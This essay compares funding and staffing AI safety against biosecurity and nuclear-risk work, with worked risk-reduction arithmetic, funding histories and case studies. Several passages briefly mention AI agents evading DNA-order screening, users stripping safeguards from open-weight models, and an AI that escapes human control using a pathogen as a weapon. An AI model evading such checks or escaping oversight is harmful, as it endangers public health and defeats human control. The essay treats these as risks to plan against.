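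Advances in AI and biology are already making the screening of DNA orders less effective. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report for Sentinel Bio that checking only gene-length orders is inadequate because of new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces, and that AI agents may be able to evade many current screening methods. They are working on better methods and on controls elsewhere in the supply chain, including contract laboratories and live pathogens. They also say they would make screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough, which makes their earlier enthusiasm for screening more credible.

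Screening also does nothing about natural pandemics, and little about an accident in a government laboratory that has permission to work with the pathogen. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, says that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which help whether a pandemic is natural or man-made.

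Protective equipment has the same broad reach. A good mask filters an airborne virus wherever it came from, and a government can stockpile masks before anyone knows what the next pathogen will be. A stockpile is useful only if it is large enough, in good condition and quick to reach essential workers. The Institute for Progress sees equipment, vaccines and antibody drugs as the long-term solution, and DNA screening as a way to gain time while countries build them up. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

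Every nuclear launch order has to pass through a small number of people and systems. A government could require confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before it treats an alarm as real, or stop planning to launch missiles before incoming warheads land. Such rules would guard against both a faulty AI system and a mistake like the American false alarm of 1979.

Suppose accidents make up a quarter of the 4 points of nuclear risk in the example, and new rules halve that quarter, removing 0.5 points. Work on AI's contribution to nuclear risk, which is 1 point, would have to halve that contribution to remove as much. But only nuclear-armed governments can make these rules, and outsiders may struggle to persuade them, so a defence minister can achieve far more at this chokepoint than a small institute, which may achieve almost nothing.

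### Two ways to save 0.6 points

General AI work, meaning a mixture of the kinds described above, applies to all 6 points of risk that are due to AI. If it removes 10% of them, total risk falls by 0.6 points. Pandemic risk in the example is 3 points, of which 2 are due to AI. Pandemic defence that removes 20% of the 3 points also lowers total risk by 0.6 points.

AI work reaches twice as much risk as pandemic defence in this example, which is what the cross-cutting argument relies on. But that advantage disappears if pandemic defence removes twice the share of the risk it reaches. If the AI programme costs $2 billion and the pandemic programme costs $1 billion, the pandemic programme removes 0.6 points of risk per billion and the AI programme removes 0.3. If the costs are reversed, the AI programme removes twice as much per billion.

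The shares of risk removed therefore matter as much as the size of the risks, and the evidence about them is poor. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey judged model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening only as a package, so we can't tell from their answer which of the two would do more. Nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research reduces direct AI risk, and McAleese's figure of one percentage point a year was a guess.

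Pandemic defence might also reduce risk by more than 0.6 points. An AI system that escaped human control might use a pathogen as a weapon, and masks and early detection would help against that too. If pathogens were involved in a third of the direct AI risk, pandemic defence would apply to another 1 point of risk and might remove 0.2 points of it. The true reduction would probably be smaller, since a capable AI system that expected good defences could choose a different weapon.

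Doing both programmes would save 1.16 points rather than 1.2, because both reduce the same AI-related pandemic risk. AI work would save 0.6 points, partly by lowering pandemic risk from 3 points to 2.8. Pandemic work would then save 20% of 2.8, or 0.56. The overlap is small, so a funder who can afford both programmes and finds them worth the price has little reason to choose between them.

### When safeguards cover only some models

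AI work reduces risk by 0.6 points, of which 0.3 come from direct AI risk, 0.2 from pandemics and 0.1 from nuclear war. The pandemic figure is based on the assumption that safeguards against biological misuse cover every model that could help an attacker, which they do not. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards on four leading models varied enormously in strength, so protection depends heavily on the least protected model an attacker can access.

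Suppose three-quarters of the attackers whom a well-protected model refuses can switch to an equally capable model without good safeguards. AI work then reduces pandemic risk by 0.05 points instead of 0.2, and its total risk reduction falls from 0.6 points to 0.45. Pandemic defence still reduces risk by 0.6 points, a third more than AI work for the same money.

The change is larger for an organisation that works only on biological safeguards. Safeguards that would remove 30% of the 2 points if every model had them, or 0.6 points, remove only 0.15 if three-quarters of attackers switch to a model without them. The organisation might then do more good by helping the weakest developer improve than by perfecting safeguards that are already strong.

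Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no safeguard of this kind is reliable, because users can remove it. Sophie, in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, notes that the best open-weight models are Chinese, while leading Western companies increasingly keep their most capable models closed. American rules for American companies would therefore not cover the models that are hardest to safeguard. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* regards open release as the strongest objection to relying mostly on physical chokepoints, since nobody can withdraw published weights the way a company can withdraw a closed model. It suggests stricter tests for models whose weights will be published than for models that stay on the company's computers.

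Safeguards on closed models can still delay attackers. If open models reach the same level of ability a year later, attackers may have to wait a year, and governments can use that year to pass screening laws and stockpile equipment. In that case, the value of the AI work depends on other people working on pandemic preparedness.

DNA screening has a similar weakness, because suppliers that do not screen undermine those that do. But governments can correct it more easily. A supplier closes its gap when it starts screening, whereas copies of an unsafe model stay in circulation even after its developer makes the next version safer.

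### One organisation and the whole field

A broad-mandate centre usually has to decide what its next few people should work on, which is a different question from how everyone working on catastrophic risk should divide the work. AI can be the right priority in one decision but not the other.

A large effect does not necessarily make AI the best place to work, mainly because of diminishing returns. The first people in a field can take the best projects, leaving harder or less useful ones for those who join later. A common simple model assumes that each doubling of a field's workforce removes the same additional share of the risk, so the value of one more person is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it.

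Suppose 3,000 people work on the 6 points of AI-related risk and 500 work on the 3 points of pandemic risk, and both problems are equally tractable. One more person would achieve three times as much on pandemics as on AI, even though the AI risk is twice as large. If all 3,500 people could be reassigned, the best division would be about 2,300 on AI and 1,200 on pandemics. So most people should work on AI, but the next several hundred should join pandemic defence.

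With only 100 people working on AI, the answer would be the opposite. A centre that moves into AI today may be making a mistake, even if it is copying a centre that made an excellent decision for the same reasons when almost nobody worked on AI. The problem is worse when organisations decide at the same time. If ten centres each notice that AI is neglected and all move, the last few may add less than they would have by staying put.

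Returns sometimes increase as more people join a field. In the Institute for Progress's model of DNA screening, there is almost no benefit until more than half of suppliers screen. A few people who raised coverage from 20% to 30% would therefore accomplish far less than the same number who raised it from 60% to 80%. Small fields may also need several people before anyone can specialise. An organisation considering such a field should ask whether enough others will join to make the work effective.

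Comparative advantage also matters, so people should do what they are good at relative to the alternatives. Imagine a computer science laboratory that would produce 5 units of benefit in AI and 1 in pandemic defence, and a public health institute that would produce 4 in AI and 3 in pandemic defence. Considered alone, each should choose AI. But if the laboratory already works on AI and has taken the best projects, the institute might produce only 2 units there. The best arrangement is then for the laboratory to work on AI and the institute on pandemics, which produces 8 units in total, compared with 7 if both work on AI. This example leaves out the expertise that an institute with decades of experience in outbreaks would lose by moving.

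### The case for moving generalists to biosecurity

Generalists, who are good at running organisations, analysing problems, writing and finishing projects, lose less specialised knowledge by switching fields, so how neglected a field is should weigh more in their choice. In *Ajeya's quick takes* on the EA Forum, Ajeya bets that a number of generalists working on AI safety and policy should now switch to biosecurity. Ajeya puts the existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%, but thinks that biosecurity is much more neglected and has more straightforward work to do, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces.

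On those figures, AI risk is 7 to 30 times as large as biological risk. To reduce risk by at least as much, a person who switches from AI to biosecurity has to remove a share of biological risk at least 7 to 30 times as large as the share of AI risk they would have removed. In the simple model above, this requires only that AI has more than 7 to 30 times as many people doing comparable work, or that each person in biosecurity can make correspondingly more progress.

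The Institute for Progress counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, although the new American policy covers them. AI safety has a few thousand researchers. The totals are not comparable, because DNA security is only one part of biosecurity, but gaps this obvious are good evidence that a capable newcomer could achieve something.

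One forum user objected that comparing percentages ignores the chance to make a future with AI go better, beyond avoiding disaster. Ajeya agreed that this could be a reason to stay in AI for someone who cares about that goal and suits the work. But she said most generalists in AI are trying to prevent takeover or ordinary misuse, so for them the comparison with biology is fair. Another user doubted that biology poses much existential risk. Someone replied by mentioning mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life, which might evade immune systems.

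Ajeya admits to not being a biology expert and relies on a colleague's estimate of biological risk. The recommendation is therefore far from certain, and it applies only to some people at the present margin. But it shows that someone can think AI is by far the largest risk and still reject premise 5 for the next person.

### The bet on when advanced AI arrives

The choice between AI and other hazards also depends partly on when superintelligence might arrive. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it arrives within five years and either solves the other problems or causes a catastrophe. A pandemic programme that takes eight years to produce its 0.6 points would then be useful only in the other 60% of cases, so its expected benefit would be 0.36 points. A stockpile of masks that is ready in two years would lose much less of its expected benefit. Short timelines therefore favour quick projects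 in every field, as well as work on AI.

Long timelines can reduce the value of present AI work. Techniques for controlling today's language models may be obsolete if the first superintelligence arrives in 2045 and works differently, while laws, trained staff and better hospitals could still be useful then. Timelines also affect estimates of the risks themselves. Ajeya says that the 1–3% estimate for biology already allows for a fairly early arrival of superintelligence, so reducing it again for that reason would count the same effect twice.

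An organisation with 20 staff may do best to plan for AGI arriving in one particular period, since it might finish nothing if it prepared for several. The field as a whole has enough people to prepare for both early and late arrival, and would be taking a large gamble if every organisation planned for the same date. 80,000 Hours, whose advice influences where many people work, now expects AGI later than it did before.

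## The objection that other risk fields lose their independence and expertise

A comparison of how much one more person would achieve in AI and in biosecurity leaves out what happens to the field that the person leaves. Critics of the move into AI say that it turns nuclear policy, biosecurity and other fields into branches of AI research, and that knowledge only those fields have then disappears. Their objection combines four claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject the rest:

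- Researchers who start from AI study the scenarios in which AI matters and overlook others.
- Risks that have nothing to do with AI lose staff and money.
- Expertise takes years to build, so a field that loses its specialists cannot quickly replace them.
- Research on AI gets worse without specialists from other fields to check it.

People make the full objection mostly in online forums, especially in response to 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AGI. Nuclear and biosecurity specialists have published some of the same complaints, such as those about narrow threat scenarios and lost funding. But they rarely blame a shift to AI, and several want their colleagues to work on AI more.

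### Which scenarios researchers study

In 2023, the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande took a small sealed container to a briefing next door to the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients for a pandemic pathogen, and he said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Hersman and Nelson (2026) retell the episode in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article in TIME, because it made a strong impression on security officials. They think the resulting concern has become too narrow.

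Rebecca Hersman used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity policy. They argue that AI companies and their advisers are preoccupied with a lone terrorist who makes a virus, and pay far less attention to states and terrorist groups. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a virus also reveal little about chemical weapons, because making a nerve agent such as sarin involves entirely different steps. Some companies publish tests for pandemics but not for chemical or explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson add that someone who uses AI to plan a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a company that watches only for viruses could miss that warning.

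Starting from AI could lead researchers to study the threats that AI multiplies most instead of the largest ones. An AI company asks how its own product might do harm, and a chatbot makes the most difference to someone who has no expert to ask. Suppose AI triples a lone attacker's yearly chance of causing a pandemic, from 0.01% to 0.03%, and raises the chance that a state weapons programme causes one from 0.20% to 0.22%. AI adds 0.02 percentage points of risk in both cases, but researchers who look for the biggest multiplier will study the lone attacker, even though the state programme is still about seven times as dangerous.

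Concentrating research on AI can also distort estimates of how much AI matters. If researchers publish only scenarios that involve AI, readers may conclude that most routes to disaster depend on it.

However, there is a good reason to test for pandemics first, because a contagious virus could kill millions, while the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people. Hersman and Nelson accept that the threats they want companies to add are smaller, but think they are more likely. Part of their disagreement with the companies is about whether to prioritise the worst attacks or the most likely ones, which has little to do with AI. Their point about states and organised groups is stronger, because a well-staffed group is also more likely than a lone attacker to succeed in making a pandemic pathogen.

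Hersman and Nelson don't count how many tests or studies cover each scenario, and practice varies between companies. Anthropic's thresholds, for example, apply to chemical as well as biological weapons, and the higher one concerns well-funded teams. Hersman and Nelson also don't want less work on AI. They propose combining governments' classified intelligence with companies' data on suspicious users, since neither side can see the whole threat. Hersman now works at GovAI, an AI governance organisation. Their proposal is a case for bringing more knowledge of weapons into AI safety, which a company could do without giving up its focus on AI.

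### Risks with no AI in them

A field can shrink if newcomers stop arriving, even if nobody leaves. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* (2025), BiologyTranslated describes moving from clinical medicine to biosecurity after finding 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems and receiving its career coaching. BiologyTranslated thinks a site devoted only to AGI would probably have put them off effective altruism altogether. They add that BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, has also cut back on biosecurity in favour of AI, so more than one route into biosecurity may have narrowed at about the same time.

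One commenter replied to the post that the most influential people in effective altruism had favoured AI for years, and that saying so openly helps young people make up their own minds. Another hoped that Probably Good, a different career-advice organisation, would fill the gap. If it does, biosecurity may lose few recruits. BiologyTranslated's experience shows how the harm could happen, but a single case isn't enough to tell how common it is.

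The damage to a field also depends on how many other people do the same work. Thousands of epidemiologists would remain if a centre moved two of them to AI, but there may be hardly anyone left if it moved two people who study how to feed the world after a supervolcanic eruption. Governments already pay for asteroid surveys, so asteroid detection would probably survive a loss of interest among catastrophic-risk researchers. Small subjects with no other sponsor are much more exposed. But Ord estimates that natural hazards pose little existential risk, so someone who cares mainly about existential catastrophe might accept losing this expertise.

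Losing research on the parts of nuclear and biological risk that don't involve AI would be harder to accept. In the earlier rough calculation for nuclear war, AI accounted for about a quarter of the risk in the bad case. A funder who required an AI element in every nuclear project would exclude much of the work on the other three-quarters, such as research on how a border war between India and Pakistan could escalate.

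Nuclear funders have not concentrated their grants on AI. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists 20 grants announced that January. Only one, for $400,000, is mainly about AI. Another funds a crisis simulation that uses AI as a tool. The rest cover subjects such as talks between American and Russian experts, China's stocks of nuclear material, and ways to stop a war after the first nuclear strike.

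Carnegie also leads a group of funders called the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026) lists the titles of the group's first 12 projects. None of the titles mentions AI, although one mentions emerging technologies, and three are about outer space.

### Why nuclear-policy funding fell

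Nuclear policy has nevertheless lost a lot of funding. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimates that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020. About $15 million of that, or roughly a third, came from the MacArthur Foundation, which then left the field. Ord cited 45%, but the two figures may cover different years or kinds of grant.

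The yearly totals below come from *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that cites a database of peace and security grants as its source.

| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

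Funding fell by about two-thirds from 2018 to 2021. The real drop may have been smaller, because a few large multi-year grants can inflate one year's total and databases of this kind often miss recent grants. Most of the drop happened before MacArthur announced its exit in 2021, and all of it happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

MacArthur's explanation for leaving nuclear security does not involve AI. The foundation spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020 on one of its "Big Bets", large programmes with a fixed end date. The ultimate goal was to eliminate stockpiles of material that countries could use in nuclear weapons. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, outside evaluators found in 2020 that the grantees had significantly helped to reduce nuclear risk. But the evaluators saw no clear path to a stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 or a negotiated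 agreement on the material by 2030. Valerie Chang, who ran the programme, gives much the same account in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

Critics in the field who attacked this reasoning didn't mention AI either. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asks why MacArthur didn't simply choose a more achievable nuclear goal. Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* blames changing fashions among funders and new leadership that wanted to spend the money on other problems, including homelessness. Krepon and the association had both received MacArthur money, so they were not neutral, but they had good reason to name AI if they thought it was responsible.

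Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year once MacArthur's last grants ended in 2023, because another funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give about $10 million a year. A second setback, also unrelated to AI, came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with the Future Fund, a charity it financed. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* explains that the Future Fund had been going to fill the gap with about $10 million a year.

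So AI did not cause the decline, but it may have slowed the recovery. A donor who cares about catastrophic risk in general might well give to AI after hearing that it affects every other risk. Nobody seems to have measured how much money nuclear policy has lost this way. Longview Philanthropy now lists ten people working on AI grants and four on nuclear weapons, but its nuclear team might be just as small even if no donor had switched.

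The MacArthur Foundation moved into AI in 2025, four years after announcing that it would leave nuclear policy. Its *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year commitment by ten foundations, which at $100 million a year is more than twice Toma's figure for all nuclear philanthropy. But the money is for democracy, education, culture, work and security, and MacArthur's new AI programme is about the economy and the workforce. Very little of this looks like work on catastrophic risk, so MacArthur's move is a poor example of AI safety absorbing another risk field.

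### Expertise that takes years to rebuild

The decline, whatever its cause, suggests what a field risks when a major funder leaves. MacArthur provided $400,000 of the Arms Control Association's $1.6 million budget, or a quarter. The association had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff, so losing that money without replacing it could have eliminated about three jobs. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" across the field.

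Three years later, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) reported that support for nuclear research and for training new experts had "dwindled". Neither source gives the number of specialists who left. Toma was urging funders to step in and Carnegie was trying to recruit them, so both had reason to stress the danger. There is good evidence that the field lost funding, but much weaker evidence that it lost expertise.

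Some knowledge is hard to recover. In the 2000s, American engineers tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads. The government had kept few records of the process, and almost all the people who knew it had retired or left, so the engineers needed years to work it out again. They eventually found that the process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers had not understood.

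Much of nuclear policy, unlike the making of warhead materials, can be learned from books and treaties. But it also depends on personal relationships, and a newcomer may need years to earn the trust of Russian counterparts. Carnegie's January 2026 grants include $350,000 for unofficial talks between American and Russian experts, partly to sustain relationships that could help in a crisis. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* pays for similar talks to keep communication open when official diplomacy stops.

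The loss can also take a long time to show. Suppose a field has 100 specialists, who each train for ten years and then work for 30. About 3.3 retire each year and the same number finish training. If the field recruits no trainees for five years, the number of specialists stays at 100 for the first ten years, because people already in training keep qualifying. It then falls to about 83 by year fifteen. A funder who noticed the shortage then and paid for extra trainees would wait another ten years for them to qualify.

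The main thing nuclear policy could lose when donors leave is independent judgement. One reply to the objection is that governments will always employ nuclear experts, and the US is unlikely to run out of people who understand missiles. Toma puts US government spending on nuclear weapons at $63.4 billion a year, roughly 1,500 times the $42 million a year expected from private donors after MacArthur's exit. But a government employee may not be free to say publicly that a new missile is unnecessary or dangerous, so a larger defence budget doesn't replace the judgement of independent experts.

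Not all existing capacity is worth keeping, either. Toma thinks donors sometimes keep weak organisations on "philanthropic life-support", with too little money to do their job, and that some of them should close. New money for a different approach could then do more good than restoring every old grant. This is a reason to be selective about what to preserve, but little reason to leave the field altogether.

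AI might replace some of the lost expertise. Models already outscore most virologists on written tests, and they could probably help a small organisation analyse treaties or estimate the size of an arsenal. They are much less able to replace relationships between people in rival countries. A centre with no specialists left may also be unable to notice when a model is wrong.

### Specialists as a check on AI research

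Specialists can correct exaggerated ideas about what AI will do, as the dispute over whether AI could expose hidden submarines shows. Without them, an organisation could spend years studying a physically implausible route to catastrophe.

One reader of 80,000 Hours' announcement argued that the prospect of AI arriving soon makes experience in other fields more valuable. If transformative AI is five years away, the reader wrote, people who have spent their careers reducing nuclear risk need to do their most effective work now, whether or not they believe AI will arrive that soon. 80,000 Hours staff mostly agreed, and added that these people could benefit from considering how short timelines affect their work.

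The reader is right about people who are already experts. If training takes ten years, nobody who starts today can be ready in five, so a centre that retrained its nuclear analysts as beginners in AI could not replace their expertise in time. But the same reasoning weakens the case for training new specialists, who might not be ready until after the period that matters most. Short timelines therefore support keeping experienced people more than they support BiologyTranslated's wish to keep many career paths open.

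Specialists can be badly wrong about AI, though. Virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners using AI would succeed in the Active Site trial. In July 2025, cyber experts judged that AI had made little difference to attackers, but that judgement was out of date by late 2026. Some old assumptions need revising, and people who follow AI closely may notice this first.

It helps if specialists are free to conclude that AI doesn't matter much. In September 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded $3.2 million to researchers studying how emerging technologies affect nuclear risk. In a later Carnegie feature, many of them warn that policymakers understand the subject poorly, but some argue there is too little evidence that new technology has fundamentally changed nuclear strategy. James McKeon, who helps run Carnegie's nuclear grants, welcomes the disagreement. A researcher whose salary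 depends on AI being important might find it harder to give the sceptical answer.

Teaching specialists about AI may be a cheaper way to combine the two kinds of knowledge than moving them into AI jobs. Carnegie's one AI grant in January 2026 supports a programme that gives mid-career nuclear practitioners a grounding in AI and introduces them to people in that field (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator*). Sylvia Mishra, the institute's director of nuclear policy, calls nuclear and AI policy "often siloed worlds".

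More than 100 people applied for the accelerator's first cohort and 26 got places, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). The participants include people from the US armed forces, civilian agencies and national laboratories, and they can stay in nuclear policy. If the $400,000 paid for this group alone, the program cost about $15,000 a person.

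Some people want nuclear experts to go further and help govern AI itself. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* argues that these experts are used to technology with both peaceful and destructive uses, and that governments must act on AI before a catastrophe forces them to. Nuclear experts may well have useful experience of inspections and crisis communication. But advising on AI takes time away from their work on nuclear weapons, and the same few people are in wide demand. For example, Mishra and Michael Horowitz, who testified about China's undersea strategy, both took part in the Federation of American Scientists' project on AI and global risk.

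### Money with an AI condition

The most practical reply to the objection is that AI brings money and attention to fields that badly need both, and the Federation's project is a good test of that reply. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* lists the Federation among the recipients of the foundation's last nuclear grants. In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave the Federation $1.5 million for the 18-month project. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) presents the project as continuing the purpose for which atomic scientists founded the organisation.

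The project did not replace the nuclear team. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists thanks four members of its Nuclear Information Project, which tracks the world's arsenals. Two of them, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle and Eliana Johns, also lead a separate two-year study of whether new technology can track missile submarines and mobile launchers. Carnegie is paying $500,000 for it, according to the Federation's *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2025). Nuclear experts are therefore investigating one of the main claims about AI and nuclear war, with money from a nuclear funder. Jon Wolfsthal, who directed the Federation's global risk programme when the AI project began, left before it ended, but nothing indicates that he left because of it.

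Specialists also played a large part in the AI project. The 64 participants who agreed to be named include James Acton and Tong Zhao, who study nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and the biosecurity experts Tom Inglesby, Gigi Gronvall and Jaime Yassif. AI safety researchers attended too. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) page lists six workshop memos, two of which are about nuclear weapons. The nuclear specialists Ankit Panda and Austin Long wrote the background papers for a later workshop, described in a Federation of American Scientists (2026) report on AI and nuclear risk.

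The project took little time from other work. If each of 300 participants gave it one day, the total was less than a year and a half of one person's working time. It also brought together people who had been working separately. The Federation says it began the project because nuclear, biological, cyber and AI experts lacked a common language for discussing these risks.

But the grant did influence which questions the Federation studied. Its global risk programme also covers asteroids and natural pandemics. Four of the project's six roundtables paired AI with a single area: nuclear weapons, biology, cybersecurity or military decisions. The fifth was about AGI, and the sixth about how AI affects several areas at once. None was about asteroids. This is reasonable for a project about AI, but it means that grants like this, however large, would not pay for research on risks that AI barely affects.

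The Federation's conclusion is also close to its funder's view. It describes AI as the first technology to reshape global risk across so many fields so quickly, and says risk is moving from separate domains to whole systems. Taken too far, this could suggest that separate nuclear and biological fields are out of date. But the Federation also says that AI interacts with existing risks rather than replacing them, and some of its recommendations would be useful without AI. It also included people who think AI is overhyped. There is no way to know whether the Federation would have made AI so central if its funding had been unrestricted.

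AI money is also small compared with the funding nuclear policy has lost. The Future of Life Institute's grant came to $1 million a year for work on several hazards, while MacArthur had given about $15 million a year for nuclear work alone. The institute also recommended $315,975 for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but the institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) says the money is for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information control and military systems. The articles may be valuable, but they do little to restore nuclear expertise.

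AI may do more to help nuclear policy by attracting new donors. When Carnegie launched its consortium, Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, said she hoped to attract funders who worry about disruptive technologies as well as traditional supporters of peace work. The consortium began with up to $10.2 million over two years, about a third of MacArthur's former yearly giving. Longview, which helped found the consortium, names the connection between AI and nuclear weapons as a particular focus of its nuclear fund, but the 12 projects the consortium chose are mostly about other things. In this case, interest in AI may have helped raise money that specialists could spend more widely.

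The field could still use far more money. The consortium received nearly 500 applications. Longview says the $5.4 million it awarded came from more than $68 million in promising proposals, so about 92% of the amount requested was not funded. A donor who wanted to preserve nuclear expertise would have plenty of projects to choose from, with or without AI.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works mainly on nuclear and biological risks, created a programme called FutureSafe to study how AI and other new technologies could affect those risks. The programme's first product, a report (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025), recommends that Congress set up a commission on innovation in nuclear security and find ways to involve commercial technology companies. The research began with 30 interviews with experts in nuclear security and emerging technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's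 *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security*.

The initiative starts with a hazard, so AI matters only if it makes the use of nuclear weapons more or less likely. That should give nuclear specialists more control over the research than they would have in a project that starts with AI and looks for hazards it might affect. But the selection problem remains, because the initiative asked its experts which risks from AI and other emerging technologies could lead to nuclear use, so they talked about technology. It could first have asked them what was most likely to lead to nuclear use, and counted how many mentioned AI unprompted.
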